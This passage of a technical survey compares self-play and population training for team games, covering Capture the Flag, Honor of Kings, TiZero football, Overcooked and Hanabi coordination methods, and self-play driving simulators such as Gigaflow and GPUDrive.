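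This replaced much of the manual work OpenAI's staff did to set OpenAI Five's rewards, but people still chose the 13 events and decided whether each was good or bad.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested cooperation without fighting by having pairs of identical agents collect flags on unfamiliar maps with no opponents. Each row of the table changes one part of the system above it.

| Training | Flags per game |
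|---|---|
| Self-play, with Quake's standard points as rewards | 9 |
| Population, with Quake's standard points | 14 |
| Population, with evolved rewards | 23 |
| Population, with evolved rewards and a two-speed memory | 37 |

The two-speed memory consists of one LSTM that updates at every step, another that updates less often, and a separate store of past experience. This memory raised the flag count more than either of the other changes did. The gain from using a population is hard to interpret because the population also tuned the agents' learning settings, and the self-play agent did not get this tuning. The test rewards quick navigation as well as coordination.

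In the full game, an agent trained by self-play on wins alone learned nothing, whereas OpenAI's experiment produced coordinated fighting by rewarding only wins. The time horizon may explain the difference. DeepMind's discount factor of 0.99, at 15 steps per second, gives a horizon of under seven seconds in a five-minute game, so the result could hardly affect what the agent learned about earlier decisions. OpenAI had lengthened its horizon to about an hour. DeepMind's failed run is therefore poor evidence that a team game needs rewards for intermediate events.

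### People as opponents and as teammates

Forty people with experience of such games played in tournaments on indoor maps that neither they nor the agents had seen before. The organisers randomly mixed people and agents as teammates and opponents, and didn't let the people talk. Teams of two people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents.

The agents had quick reactions and good aim. They tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people, and 80% of their attempts succeeded, compared with 48% of people's. When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents still beat a team of scripted bots more often than people did, but their average lead in flags was about the same as people's. Good aim seems to explain much of the agents' advantage, though the agents had no chance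 to adapt to the lower accuracy.

People beat a pair of agents only when partnered with an agent, and even then their estimated chance of winning was 5%. Jaderberg and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents could cooperate with teammates they had never met. The evidence is weak, because a strong player helps its team even if it ignores its partner. A better test would compare a person's contribution with that of a partner who stands still.

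Two professional games testers also spent hours looking for weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents. On a single complicated map, they won consistently after six hours of practice. They mapped the routes the agents used most and talked to coordinate flag captures that avoided those routes. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time, even after twelve hours. The team that won ten games in a row against OpenAI Five had also found a plan that kept working. Dota 2 always uses the same basic map, which probably makes such plans easier to reuse.

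Each DeepMind agent trained on about 450,000 games, a little over four years of play. The total for all 30 agents is roughly 130 years, compared with OpenAI's count of 45,000 years for OpenAI Five. DeepMind ran 1,920 copies of the game at once, but Jaderberg and colleagues don't give the number of GPUs, so the two projects' total computing can't be compared.

### More heroes in Honor of Kings

Tencent's Honor of Kings is a five-against-five game with heroes, lanes and towers. OpenAI Five's 17 heroes allow 4.9 million pairings of two teams, while the 40 in Tencent's system allow about 214 billion. If the line-ups are random from the start of training, an untrained agent has to learn each hero's abilities while its teammates and opponents keep changing.

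*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes Tencent's solution, which has three stages:

1. Tencent divided the 40 heroes into four groups of ten, and each group into two fixed teams. It used records of human games to choose teams with about equal chances of winning. A separate network then learned to play each group by self-play.
2. Tencent combined the four specialists into one larger network, a process called distillation. The new network played the same fixed line-ups, and training pushed its action probabilities and value estimates towards those of the specialist for that line-up.
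3. The combined network continued self-play with random line-ups drawn from all 40 heroes.

In the second stage, the new network chose the actions itself and was trained on the specialists' outputs. It therefore learned what to do after its own mistakes, including in situations a specialist would have avoided.

Tencent compared this approach with training on random line-ups from the start, using the same hardware. The goal for both was to match the skill of an agent trained with only ten heroes.

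| Heroes | Method | Specialists | Distillation | Random line-ups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Random from the start | – | – | 192 hours | 192 hours |
| 20 | Specialists first | 72 hours | 48 hours | 24 hours | 144 hours |
| 40 | Random from the start | – | – | Over 480 hours | Not finished |
| 40 | Specialists first | 144 hours | 48 hours | 144 hours | 336 hours |

With 40 heroes, an agent trained on random line-ups was 400 Elo points below the target after 480 hours, so it would win about one game in eleven against an opponent at the target level. OpenAI had a similar problem with 25 heroes.

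Going from 20 to 40 heroes multiplies the number of possible pairings of line-ups by about 4,600, but the staged method took only 2.3 times as long. Most of what the network learned about a hero must therefore have carried over to new line-ups. But the final stage took six times as long. If training time kept growing at that rate, the full game would take very long to train, since Honor of Kings had 101 heroes in October 2020. Tencent was then still training a version for all of them.

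A larger pool also makes choosing heroes harder. OpenAI's method of predicting the result of every possible pairing of teams isn't practical with 214 billion pairings. Tencent trained one network to predict the winner from the ten heroes and another to judge unfinished drafts, then used both to search only promising choices. Teams chosen this way won 68% of games against teams made by always picking the hero with the highest win rate.

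### What else Tencent changed

Like OpenAI Five, Tencent's agent used one network for all five heroes, detailed data from the game and hand-set rewards. A kill was worth 1, a death −1 and destroying the enemy base 2.5. The value function made five separate estimates, for collecting resources, kills and deaths, damage, attacks on buildings, and winning. During training, the function also received information about opponents that the players couldn't see, much as Berner and colleagues had suggested for OpenAI Five. In Tencent's tests, both the hidden information and the separate estimates made the agent stronger.

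Tencent also changed PPO's clipping. In the standard version, if an action has advantage −1 and has become ten times as likely since the game was played, it contributes −10 to the objective. A few such samples can dominate an update, especially when many of the games come from older versions of the network. Tencent limited the contribution to three times the advantage, or −3 in this example. This also improved the final agent.

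The run for 40 heroes used 320 GPUs and 35,000 CPUs for 336 hours. That is about 108,000 GPU-hours, excluding earlier experiments, or roughly a thirteenth of the estimate for Rerun. Tencent's cluster could run six or seven experiments of this size at once. The network had 17 million parameters, about a ninth as many as OpenAI Five's.

From February to April 2020, the agent won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams. Both sides chose from the 40 heroes, with no restrictions on items. The agent responded in 193 milliseconds and made about as many actions per minute as top players. In the first five days of May, it won 627,280 of 642,047 games against the public, or 97.7%. Only players at about the highest rank could take part, so they were probably stronger on average than OpenAI Five's opponents in the Arena.

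Players could try as often as they liked, and Tencent offered a title and in-game rewards for winning. The agent lost 14,767 games. It is unclear from this total whether many players won a few games each or some found a strategy they could repeat.

The agent seldom used the usual opening, which assigns particular kinds of hero to each lane. A professional coach called the way it divided resources "a bit weird but effective" and said that copying parts of its style gave his players slightly more gold and experience at some points in the game. Tencent also built a preliminary AI to take over for players who lose their connection. This AI has to work with human teammates, but *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports no test of how well it did so.

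### How well plain PPO works for teams

The Capture the Flag and Honor of Kings systems made so many changes at once that it is hard to judge the basic learning algorithm on its own. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) tested PPO on smaller tasks, using a desktop computer with one GPU. Many researchers thought PPO needed too much experience for such tasks and preferred methods that store and reuse old experience. One of these, QMix, learns how valuable each player's actions are to the team as a whole.

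Yu and colleagues gave every player on a team the same reward, and usually the same network. They tested two versions of PPO. The value function could use information from the whole game in MAPPO, but only the individual player's observations in IPPO. They tuned PPO and QMix with equally large hyperparameter searches.

The better version of MAPPO had a median win rate of at least 84% in each of 23 small StarCraft II battles against scripted opponents. QMix did about as well in the easy battles but fell to 9% in one of the hardest. In six short football exercises, such as scoring from a corner, PPO succeeded 66% to 95% of the time, compared with 3% to 16% for QMix. PPO also matched specialised methods in the cooperative card game Hanabi.

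The extra information for the value function made little difference in most StarCraft battles, but it helped in some large ones. With 27 soldiers facing 30, MAPPO won 94% of games and IPPO 70%. In Hanabi, the two scored about the same with two players, but with five players MAPPO averaged 23.0 points out of 25 and IPPO 20.8. This fits the idea that working out who deserves credit gets harder as teams grow.

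Two of the practical findings match OpenAI's. Each task had a minimum batch size below which the final result was poor, as in hide-and-seek. Reusing data too often also hurt performance. In hard StarCraft battles, training 15 times on each batch gave poor results, while 5 or 10 times worked well. Researchers training a single simulated robot often reuse data tens of times. Yu and colleagues suggest that teams are more sensitive to reuse because each player has to adapt to changes in all the others, so smaller updates keep learning stable.

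These experiments support OpenAI's choice of a simple algorithm and show that the algorithm doesn't always need enormous resources. But they involve no opponents that learn, so they provide little evidence about self-play. The tasks are also much shorter than a game of Dota 2, and nearly all teammates had the same abilities.

### A full football team

A complete football match is a harder test of the same approach. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained TiZero, a system that plays Google Research Football, a simulated game with 11 players on each side. TiZero controls the ten outfield players, and a simple script controls the goalkeeper. A match lasts five minutes, or 3,000 timesteps, and each player chooses from 19 actions such as passing, shooting and sprinting.

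Random play rarely leads to a goal, so TiZero began with easier matches. At the lowest of ten difficulty levels, its players started near the opposing goal and faced slow opponents who tired easily. When the team did well enough, the system moved it to the next level, where it played against a copy of the agent from the previous level.

Once TiZero had reached full matches, training alternated between two kinds of self-play. In the first, the team played its latest saved version 80% of the time and older versions the other 20%, the same split as OpenAI Five. In the second, it played all its saved versions, but most often those that were hard to beat. It was 25 times as likely to face an opponent it beat half the time as one it beat 90% of the time.

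TiZero also applied PPO's clipping to the whole team instead of to each player. If the chosen action of each of ten players becomes 3% more likely, each player's ratio of new to old probability is 1.03, within the usual limit of 1.2, but the team's ratio is 1.03^10, or about 1.34. Clipping the team's ratio prevents many small changes from adding up to a large one. In smaller cooperative games, this did as well as MAPPO or better, and in football it reduced the GPU memory needed from 196 to 121 gigabytes.

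Lin and colleagues describe the players as making separate decisions, but they also say that the main part of the network runs only once for the whole team. Its output goes to every player, and the network then adds the player's identifying number. If that is right, the players share a memory as well as parameters, which makes coordination easier than it was for OpenAI Five's heroes.

### Was it teamwork?

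TiZero won 85% of its evaluation matches and lost 6.5%. Its opponents included TiKick, an earlier system that had learned from recorded matches, and the winner of a 2020 competition with over 1,000 entries. In October 2022, TiZero ranked first on a public platform for football programs. All these opponents were programs, so the results don't show how well it would play against people.

To measure cooperation, Lin and colleagues counted passes and assists, which are passes that lead directly to a goal.

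| Average per match | TiZero | TiKick | Game's own "hard" opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 19.2 | 7.0 | 11.5 |
| Successful passes | 73% | 65% | 66% |
| Assists | 1.30 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Goals | 3.42 | 1.79 | 0.52 |

TiZero passed more, but its rewards encouraged passing. Every player on the team received 1 for a goal, and a successful pass before a goal added 0.05. Players also received a small penalty when teammates stood too close together. Some of the passing and spreading out may therefore be a result of these added rewards and penalties, rather than of the team learning that such play helps it win.

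TiZero had more assists mostly because it scored far more goals. Its goals were no more likely to come from a teammate's pass than those of the game's own hard opponent, a much weaker program. Both had 38 assists per 100 goals, and TiKick had 34.

Training took 45 days on 800 CPUs and two A100 GPUs, a total of 2,160 GPU-hours. This is about a fiftieth of what Tencent used, though the GPUs and the games were different. Training on the easy levels quickly brought the agent to just below the standard of the game's hard opponent, and the rest of its improvement came from self-play. Lin and colleagues also compared their self-play scheme with simpler ones on noughts and crosses and a small form of Connect Four. Their scheme did best on both, but these are two-player board games, so the results don't measure how much it helped a football team.

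### What the differences cost

| | Capture the Flag | Honor of Kings | TiZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Pixels | Data from the game | Data from the game |
| Training partners | Other agents in a population of 30 | Copies of the same network | Copies of the same network |
| Intermediate rewards | Evolved | Set by hand | Set by hand |
| Main source of variety | New maps | 40 heroes | Levels of difficulty and past opponents |
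| GPU-hours | Not reported | About 108,000 | 2,160 |

DeepMind trained its Capture the Flag agents from images with a reinforcement learning algorithm other than PPO, which shows that a team game needs neither PPO nor precise data from the game. Evolving the rewards meant that people didn't have to set them, but it required 30 agents to learn at once. Learning from images also required rendering one for every decision, which was manageable with small images from a 1999 game but would have taken far more computation in Dota 2. Tencent and Lin and colleagues avoided both the large group of agents and the rendering, but had to decide which information to give their agents and which events to reward.

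The systems performed best with the kinds of variety included in their training. DeepMind's agents played well on new maps and in teams of one to four, although they had trained only in pairs. Tencent's agent could play 40 heroes but had not trained with the other 61. Tencent's results also qualify OpenAI's conclusion that scale was what Dota 2 had needed. With random line-ups, an agent that trained 40% longer was still far behind the one that had learned from specialists.

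## Overcooked and Hanabi: cooperating with partners not met in training

Individual skill can win games of Dota 2 or simulated football, so games without opponents test cooperation more directly. The cooking game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi have become standard tests of zero-shot coordination, in which an agent must work with an unfamiliar partner without further training.

### Why playing well with a copy isn't enough

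Suppose two players each choose left or right without communicating, and score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. In self-play, both use the same policy, which chooses left with probability *p*, so their expected score is p² + (1 − p)². An untrained policy with *p* at 0.5 scores 0.5. If *p* happens to rise to 0.6, the score rises to 0.52, and training keeps raising *p* until it reaches 1. If *p* happens to fall instead, training lowers it to 0. Both runs end with a perfect score, but a player from one paired with a player from the other always scores 0.

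Each run has learned a convention, an arbitrary way of coordinating that works only if every partner follows it. If a convention consisted of one choice between two equally likely options, half of all pairs of runs would match by chance. With ten independent choices of this kind, only one pair in 1,024 would match on all of them.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to show that assuming the other player will play well is safer in competition than in cooperation. In the competitive game, an agent that plans for its opponent's best reply gets 3 points if the opponent makes that reply and 7 if the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, an agent that plans for its partner's best move gets 8 points if the partner makes that move but only 1 if the partner blunders.

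### Self-play agents in the kitchen

To test this on a larger scale, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns each of them 20 points. The five kitchens cause different problems. One is so cramped that the cooks block each other. Another is a ring-shaped corridor, where both must go around in the same direction. In a third, a counter separates the cooks, and neither can make and serve a soup alone.

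The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, divided them into two sets, and trained a network to imitate the players in each set. They then trained a PPO agent with one of these networks as its partner. The other network, which the agent had not played with in training, stood in for a person in the tests. For comparison, they also trained agents by self-play and in populations of three.

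The self-play and population agents did very well when paired with agents trained the same way. When paired with the stand-in for a human player, they struggled to match even the score of an agent that simply imitated people. The agent trained with a human model did much better with the stand-in.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, and each person played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored highest in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play). The researchers had excluded games in which people seemed to be obstructing the agent to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

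The difference was probably smaller than in simulation because people can notice an agent's habits and work around them, which the imitation networks couldn't do. In the ring, self-play agents kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents used only one and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the other.

Another explanation for the result is that the human model behaved more randomly than a trained agent, and so prepared its partner for a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but suggested testing it by training one agent on many kitchens. If this explanation is right, agents might learn to work with people without any human data.

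### Hanabi and other-play

In Hanabi, players build a stack of cards in each of five colours, from 1 up to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. They can give hints that point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number, but the number of hints is limited. Playing three cards out of order ends the game. A team can therefore do better if its hints carry extra meanings. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that its newest card was playable.

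Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, discourage such private codes by relabelling the colours at random for each player in every training game. One player's red may be the other's blue, so a rule that gives red a special meaning usually fails. Training then favours rules that treat all colours alike. Other-play looks for the policy

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

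J is the expected score when the two players use π¹ and π². Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and φ is one of them, chosen at random. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π¹, π²) instead.

In a game with ten levers, two players score only if they pull the same one. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but separately trained partners agree only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Other-play chooses the tenth lever because it is the only one that both players can tell apart from the rest. Other-play doesn't help in the left-or-right game, where neither option stands out and every policy scores 0.5 with relabelling.

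For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods and paired them up. Two of the methods also trained the network to predict whether each of its own cards was safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Average with own training partner | Average with independently trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
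| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost identical, so they can't be used to predict how badly self-play agents do with strangers. Card prediction alone helped more than other-play alone, perhaps because it led agents to act on what they knew about their cards. Some private codes also survived the relabelling. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works the same way however the colours are relabelled.

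Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The agents came from different projects, so relabelling may not account for the whole difference. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with separately trained agents of its own design, which shows that a high score with such partners doesn't guarantee a high score with people.

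Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries in advance, which is easy to write for Hanabi's colours but can be hard for other games. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, got competitive results without such a list. In k-level reasoning, an agent learns to respond to a simple player, a second agent learns to respond to the first, and so on. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, but Cui and colleagues made it work by training all the levels at the same time. The method in *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead learns the symmetries, including some that aren't simple relabellings.

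### Varied partners at several skill levels

An agent can also learn to deal with different conventions by meeting them in training. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, with a method called fictitious co-play. They first trained 32 Overcooked agents separately by self-play, so they could develop different conventions. They saved each agent three times: at the start of training, when it reached half its final reward, and at the end. They then trained a new agent with all 96 saved versions, which no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

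The weaker versions were essential. The table gives the average number of soups per game, across five kitchens, when the agent played with partners it had not trained with.

| Test partner | Trained with all three versions | Trained with final versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

People in the study often stood still, which a skilled self-play agent would rarely do but an untrained one might. The number of training partners mattered less than their range of skill. An agent trained with four partners, each at three skill levels, made 8.4 soups when paired with a model that imitated human play, and one trained with 128 partners made 10.8.

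In tests with 114 people, teams served more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a population or with a human model. People also preferred it to each of the other agents, although the preference over the human-model agent was only just significant. The human model was probably weak, because Strouse and colleagues had recorded five human games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues, and used half of them to train it.

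All the partners in fictitious co-play learned from the same reward, so they may not cover what people want to do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. A person who dislikes onions tries to make tomato soup, and the agent ruins it by adding onions.

*PopGen* (2026) tested agents with partners that did only part of the job. When the partner served soup but never fetched onions, a self-play agent put no onions in the pot in 50 games. When another partner filled the pot but never started cooking it, the self-play agent fetched 22 dishes per game and served nothing. Fictitious co-play agents also kept to dishes and serving. An agent trained with *PopGen*'s more varied partners adjusted better, adding about five onions per game when its partner added none.

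*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested a method that builds a group of partners designed to have different conventions. In a test with 25 people on the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only method to beat the average score of 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner.

### One partner and very many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, went back to ordinary self-play and varied the kitchen instead of the partner. In a single kitchen, two copies of an agent have no incentive to try another convention once they have found one that works. When the kitchen keeps changing, they face new problems and can't rely on a habit such as going to the third square from the left, so they have to learn something more general, such as taking onions to a pot.

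Their generator uses the walls of the five standard kitchens but places the pots, onions, dishes and serving points randomly. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10^17 solvable kitchens. The researchers left the five standard kitchens out of training.

Agents trained in a single kitchen scored nothing in 100 other new kitchens. More surprisingly, separately trained agents that had never seen the standard kitchens worked together better in them than agents that had trained there, including fictitious co-play agents. This could have happened because every run learned the same convention, such as always going clockwise. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired the agents with ones trained by other methods, and they kept their advantage.

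Jha and colleagues then tested the agents with 80 people in two of the standard kitchens. The agents trained on many kitchens scored higher than those trained with fictitious co-play but lower than those trained with E3T, a self-play method in which the partner sometimes acts at random and the agent learns to predict the partner's actions. But people rated the many-kitchen agents as better at coordinating and less frustrating, and collided with them less often. The researchers suggest that these agents adapt to people even when the people play poorly, which lowers their scores.

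### Varying partners and kitchens together

Varying the partners and varying the kitchens should complement each other, but combining them was hard at first. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's partly random partner to training on many kitchens, the average score with new partners in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They thought the combination probably needed a larger network and longer training.

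Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, got better results by training in two stages. They first trained six partners by self-play across many kitchens and saved each at three skill levels. They then trained a new agent with all of these partners, again across many kitchens. The agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires some prediction of the partner's next action. Without this task, the agent coordinated less well with new partners.

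One of their tests is close to the left-or-right game. Two agents have to reach the same one of two goals, whose positions vary, and stay there. Agents trained by self-play on varied positions coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both the positions and the partners were new, they scored about half as much as the agent that was also trained with varied partners. Varying the task therefore didn't prevent private conventions here. It had worked in a similar small game that Jha and colleagues tested, where the agents had to go to different goals, so whether varying the task is enough seems to depend on the game.

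Seventy-three people then played Overcooked with six types of agent. The agent trained with both kinds of variety scored highest, and people rated it the most adaptable. It also adjusted to its partner's skill. With a skilled partner, it put an onion in the nearest pot and left the partner to add the last one. With a weak partner, it put the onion in another pot that needed only one more, so that at least one soup would cook. Zhang and colleagues didn't include E3T in the comparison, although it had scored highest with people in the earlier study.

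Overcooked is also a narrow test. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) points out that the five standard kitchens have only one recipe, so an agent mainly has to work out where its partner is going. In a newer version, OvercookedV2, only one player may see the recipe, and the other has to infer it from that player's actions. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses this version to test an extension of other-play.

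### What the training costs

These experiments used far less computing than Dota 2:

| Method | Timesteps per agent | Training time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 1 billion | 3 to 8 days per agent |
| Self-play on many kitchens | 3 billion | About 5 hours |
| Varied partners and kitchens | 3 billion | About 1 day per agent |

Fictitious co-play requires training 32 partners as well as the final agent, which takes 100 to 260 GPU-days in total. Zhang and colleagues' method requires training seven agents, which takes about eight GPU-days. OpenAI's Rerun used roughly 56,000 GPU-days.

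A basic self-play run needs even less computing and takes under a minute with Madrona. Shacklett even offers a notebook that trains Overcooked agents on a free GPU in a couple of minutes. But training for longer in the same way wouldn't teach an agent to work with unfamiliar partners, because it can already score well with its copy, so nothing in training pushes it to change. Strouse and colleagues added earlier versions of partners they had already trained, which required no extra partner training and more than doubled the number of soups served when their agent played with a model that imitates humans. In these games, the choice of training partners and tasks matters more than the amount of computing, although fast simulators make it quick to train many partners.

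### Why OpenAI Five's mixed teams may have worked

Dota 2 itself may have limited OpenAI Five's private conventions, which would help explain why its exhibition game with human teammates went well. Enemies constantly disrupt a team's plans, so each hero has to cope with teammates who are dead or out of position. Teammates also share clear goals, such as destroying towers, and a hero can contribute to them without knowing exactly what the others will do. OpenAI's varied training games may also have helped, much as varied kitchens helped Jha and colleagues' agents.

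The idea that varied games prevent private conventions is only a hypothesis. Carroll and colleagues suggest that mixed teams of people and agents in Dota 2 and Capture the Flag may have done well because the agents were individually strong, with little coordination between the two. Zhang and colleagues' test with two goals is another reason not to assume the hypothesis is true.

OpenAI could have tested this directly. It had trained OpenAI Five and Rerun separately, and both could play the same version of Dota 2. If a team with some heroes controlled by each agent had done much worse against a fixed opponent than a team controlled by either agent alone, that would have been good evidence of private conventions. OpenAI reported only games in which the two agents played against each other.

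## Self-play in simulated driving and drone racing

Driving is a mixed-motive game. Each driver wants to get somewhere, which can conflict with what other drivers want, but nobody wants a crash. OpenAI's hypothesis about Dota 2 covered only games between two opposed teams, so it does not extend to driving.

A Dota 2 agent can play strangely as long as it wins, but a driving agent has to fit in with people who already follow conventions, such as which side of the road to keep to. Self-play gives agents no reason to prefer local conventions over others. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road.

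### Gigaflow

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these experiments, for which researchers at Apple built a traffic simulator called Gigaflow. It runs 38,400 small worlds at once on eight GPUs. Each world has up to 150 road users on one of 128 stretched, skewed or mirrored versions of eight synthetic maps. Road users start at random places and head for random destinations. The researchers used no recordings of human driving and scripted no situations.

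One network with 6 million parameters controls every road user, from pedestrians to trucks. For each one, it receives the positions and speeds of up to 20 others nearby, but not their destinations. Every 0.3 seconds, it chooses one of 12 combinations of changes in forward and sideways acceleration.

A driver earns 1 point for reaching its destination or a waypoint. It loses points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh braking, reversing, driving against the traffic and running red lights. Most penalties vary in size at random between drivers. The basic penalty for a collision ranges from 0 to 3, and the one for a red light from 0 to 1. Each driver receives its penalties as input, so the same network learns to drive cautiously with some penalties and recklessly with others. A driver can't see other drivers' penalties, so it has to allow for cars that may not stop.

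This provides some of the variety of population training without training separate networks. For further variety, up to 5% of drivers sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake suddenly for no reason. But all the drivers still share one network, so they could also share a private convention.

The full run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in just under ten days. It used PPO and took 1,900 GPU-hours. It cost around $8,000, at the reported rate of about $5 per million kilometres. OpenAI's Rerun used roughly 700 times as many GPU-hours, though on older chips.

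Most driving is uneventful, so the researchers filtered the samples by advantage, much as Straka and colleagues did for Generals.io, and discarded up to 80%. In shorter test runs, agents trained without this filter stopped improving at a lower level of performance. Difficult manoeuvres still took long training to learn, such as merging when an obstruction forced several lanes into one. Drivers in the far lane sometimes got through after 10 billion timesteps, and all drivers did so reliably after 100 billion.

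### Three million kilometres between incidents

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that a trained agent drives over 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years without a break, between incidents. An incident is any collision or departure from the road, but not running a red light. The two figures give an average speed of about 20 km/h, which is plausible in dense city traffic.

The test was easier than training. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' movements, replaced the random traffic lights with regular ones and left some space between cars at the start. They let the network act 15 times a second instead of about three. They also made vehicles seem slightly larger to the drivers than they were, which gave a safety margin. All 50 drivers in each world were copies of the same network with cautious settings.

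The figure therefore measures how rarely an agent has an incident among careful copies of itself, in a milder version of its training world. The researchers mention that people in the United States drive about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But people must cope with strangers, bad weather and limited vision, while police reports leave out many minor collisions that Gigaflow would count.

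### Tests in other simulators

The researchers also tested the same network, without further training, on three outside benchmarks and compared it with the best systems designed or trained for each. All scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA (average of three sets of routes) | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.16 | 94.3 |

These results are strong for an agent that had never trained in these simulators, but CARLA's roads weren't entirely new to it, because Gigaflow's eight training maps came from CARLA. nuPlan and Waymax took their scenes from recordings of real traffic, but they set the other cars' speed with a simple formula for following the car ahead. The results therefore don't show that the agent can coordinate with human drivers.

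The Waymax score, which the researchers devised themselves, also leaves little room for improvement. Gigaflow's agent collided or left the road in 0.84% of the eight-second scenes, or about once in 16 minutes of driving. By the same measure, the recorded human drivers failed in up to 0.93% of scenes, presumably because of errors in the data. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 of their agent's collisions and judged that it had caused, and could have avoided, only five. In many of the others, two objects already overlapped when the scene began.

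Another test measured how closely simulated traffic resembled real traffic. Gigaflow scored 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the best method trained on human data and 0.72 for real recordings. A policy that left every road user standing still scored 0.50, so the gaps between methods should be judged against the fairly narrow range from 0.50 to 0.72.

### Self-play on recorded traffic scenes

Also in February 2025, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues trained agents on real traffic scenes in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*. Their simulator, GPUDrive, runs on the GPU engine Madrona and contains 160,147 nine-second scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. Up to 64 agents start where real road users had been, and each has to reach the place where its real counterpart ended up. The agents don't imitate the recorded driving in between.

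An agent's only rewards are 1 for reaching its goal and −0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. The network has about 50,000 parameters and no memory, and its input covers only things within 50 metres. Training on 10,000 scenes took 24 hours on one A100 GPU.

In 10,000 new scenes, 99.81% of agents reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. Leading models trained to imitate people collided in 5% to 6% of scenes, though those models were built to resemble human driving and the counting methods differ. The agents were less reliable in unfamiliar kinds of scenes, but a few minutes of fine-tuning made them nearly perfect there.

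These failure rates look tiny because the scenes are short. If 0.75% of agents have an incident within nine seconds, that is about one incident for every 20 minutes of driving. Many real crashes also develop from situations that take longer than nine seconds to arise.

GPUDrive proved slow for this kind of work. Its developers reported about a million steps per second, but *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) measured 22,000 steps per second on one server GPU with realistic settings. This fits the 2025 training run, which processed up to 2 billion steps in a day, or about 23,000 per second. PufferDrive, a later simulator written in C, reached 745,000 in the same comparison.

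### More varied traffic

*TerraZero*, which the simulation company Applied Intuition published in July 2026, is designed to make rare situations common in training. Its maps come from Waymo, nuPlan and CARLA. For each training game, the simulator fills a map with a random selection of parked cars, crashed vehicles, construction zones and jaywalking pedestrians. It also varies the drivers' rewards and their vehicles' size and handling.

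Wu and colleagues criticise Gigaflow for leaving such situations to chance, using only a few synthetic maps, and moving pedestrians and trucks by the same equations as cars. In *TerraZero*, pedestrians, cyclists, cars and trucks each move in their own way. *SHRED* (October 2026) also gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists separate kinds of goals and rewards.

*TerraZero* runs 1.3 million agent steps per second on one server GPU and 2.8 million on eight. That is a little over twice as fast as Gigaflow, going by Gigaflow's own figure of about 1.2 million. Wu and colleagues list Gigaflow at 530,000 on eight GPUs, which would make *TerraZero* about five times as fast. *TerraZero*'s agent came first on both nuPlan's standard test and InterPlan, a set of unusual situations that require interaction with other road users, and Wu and colleagues describe it as the first fully learned driver to do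 so.

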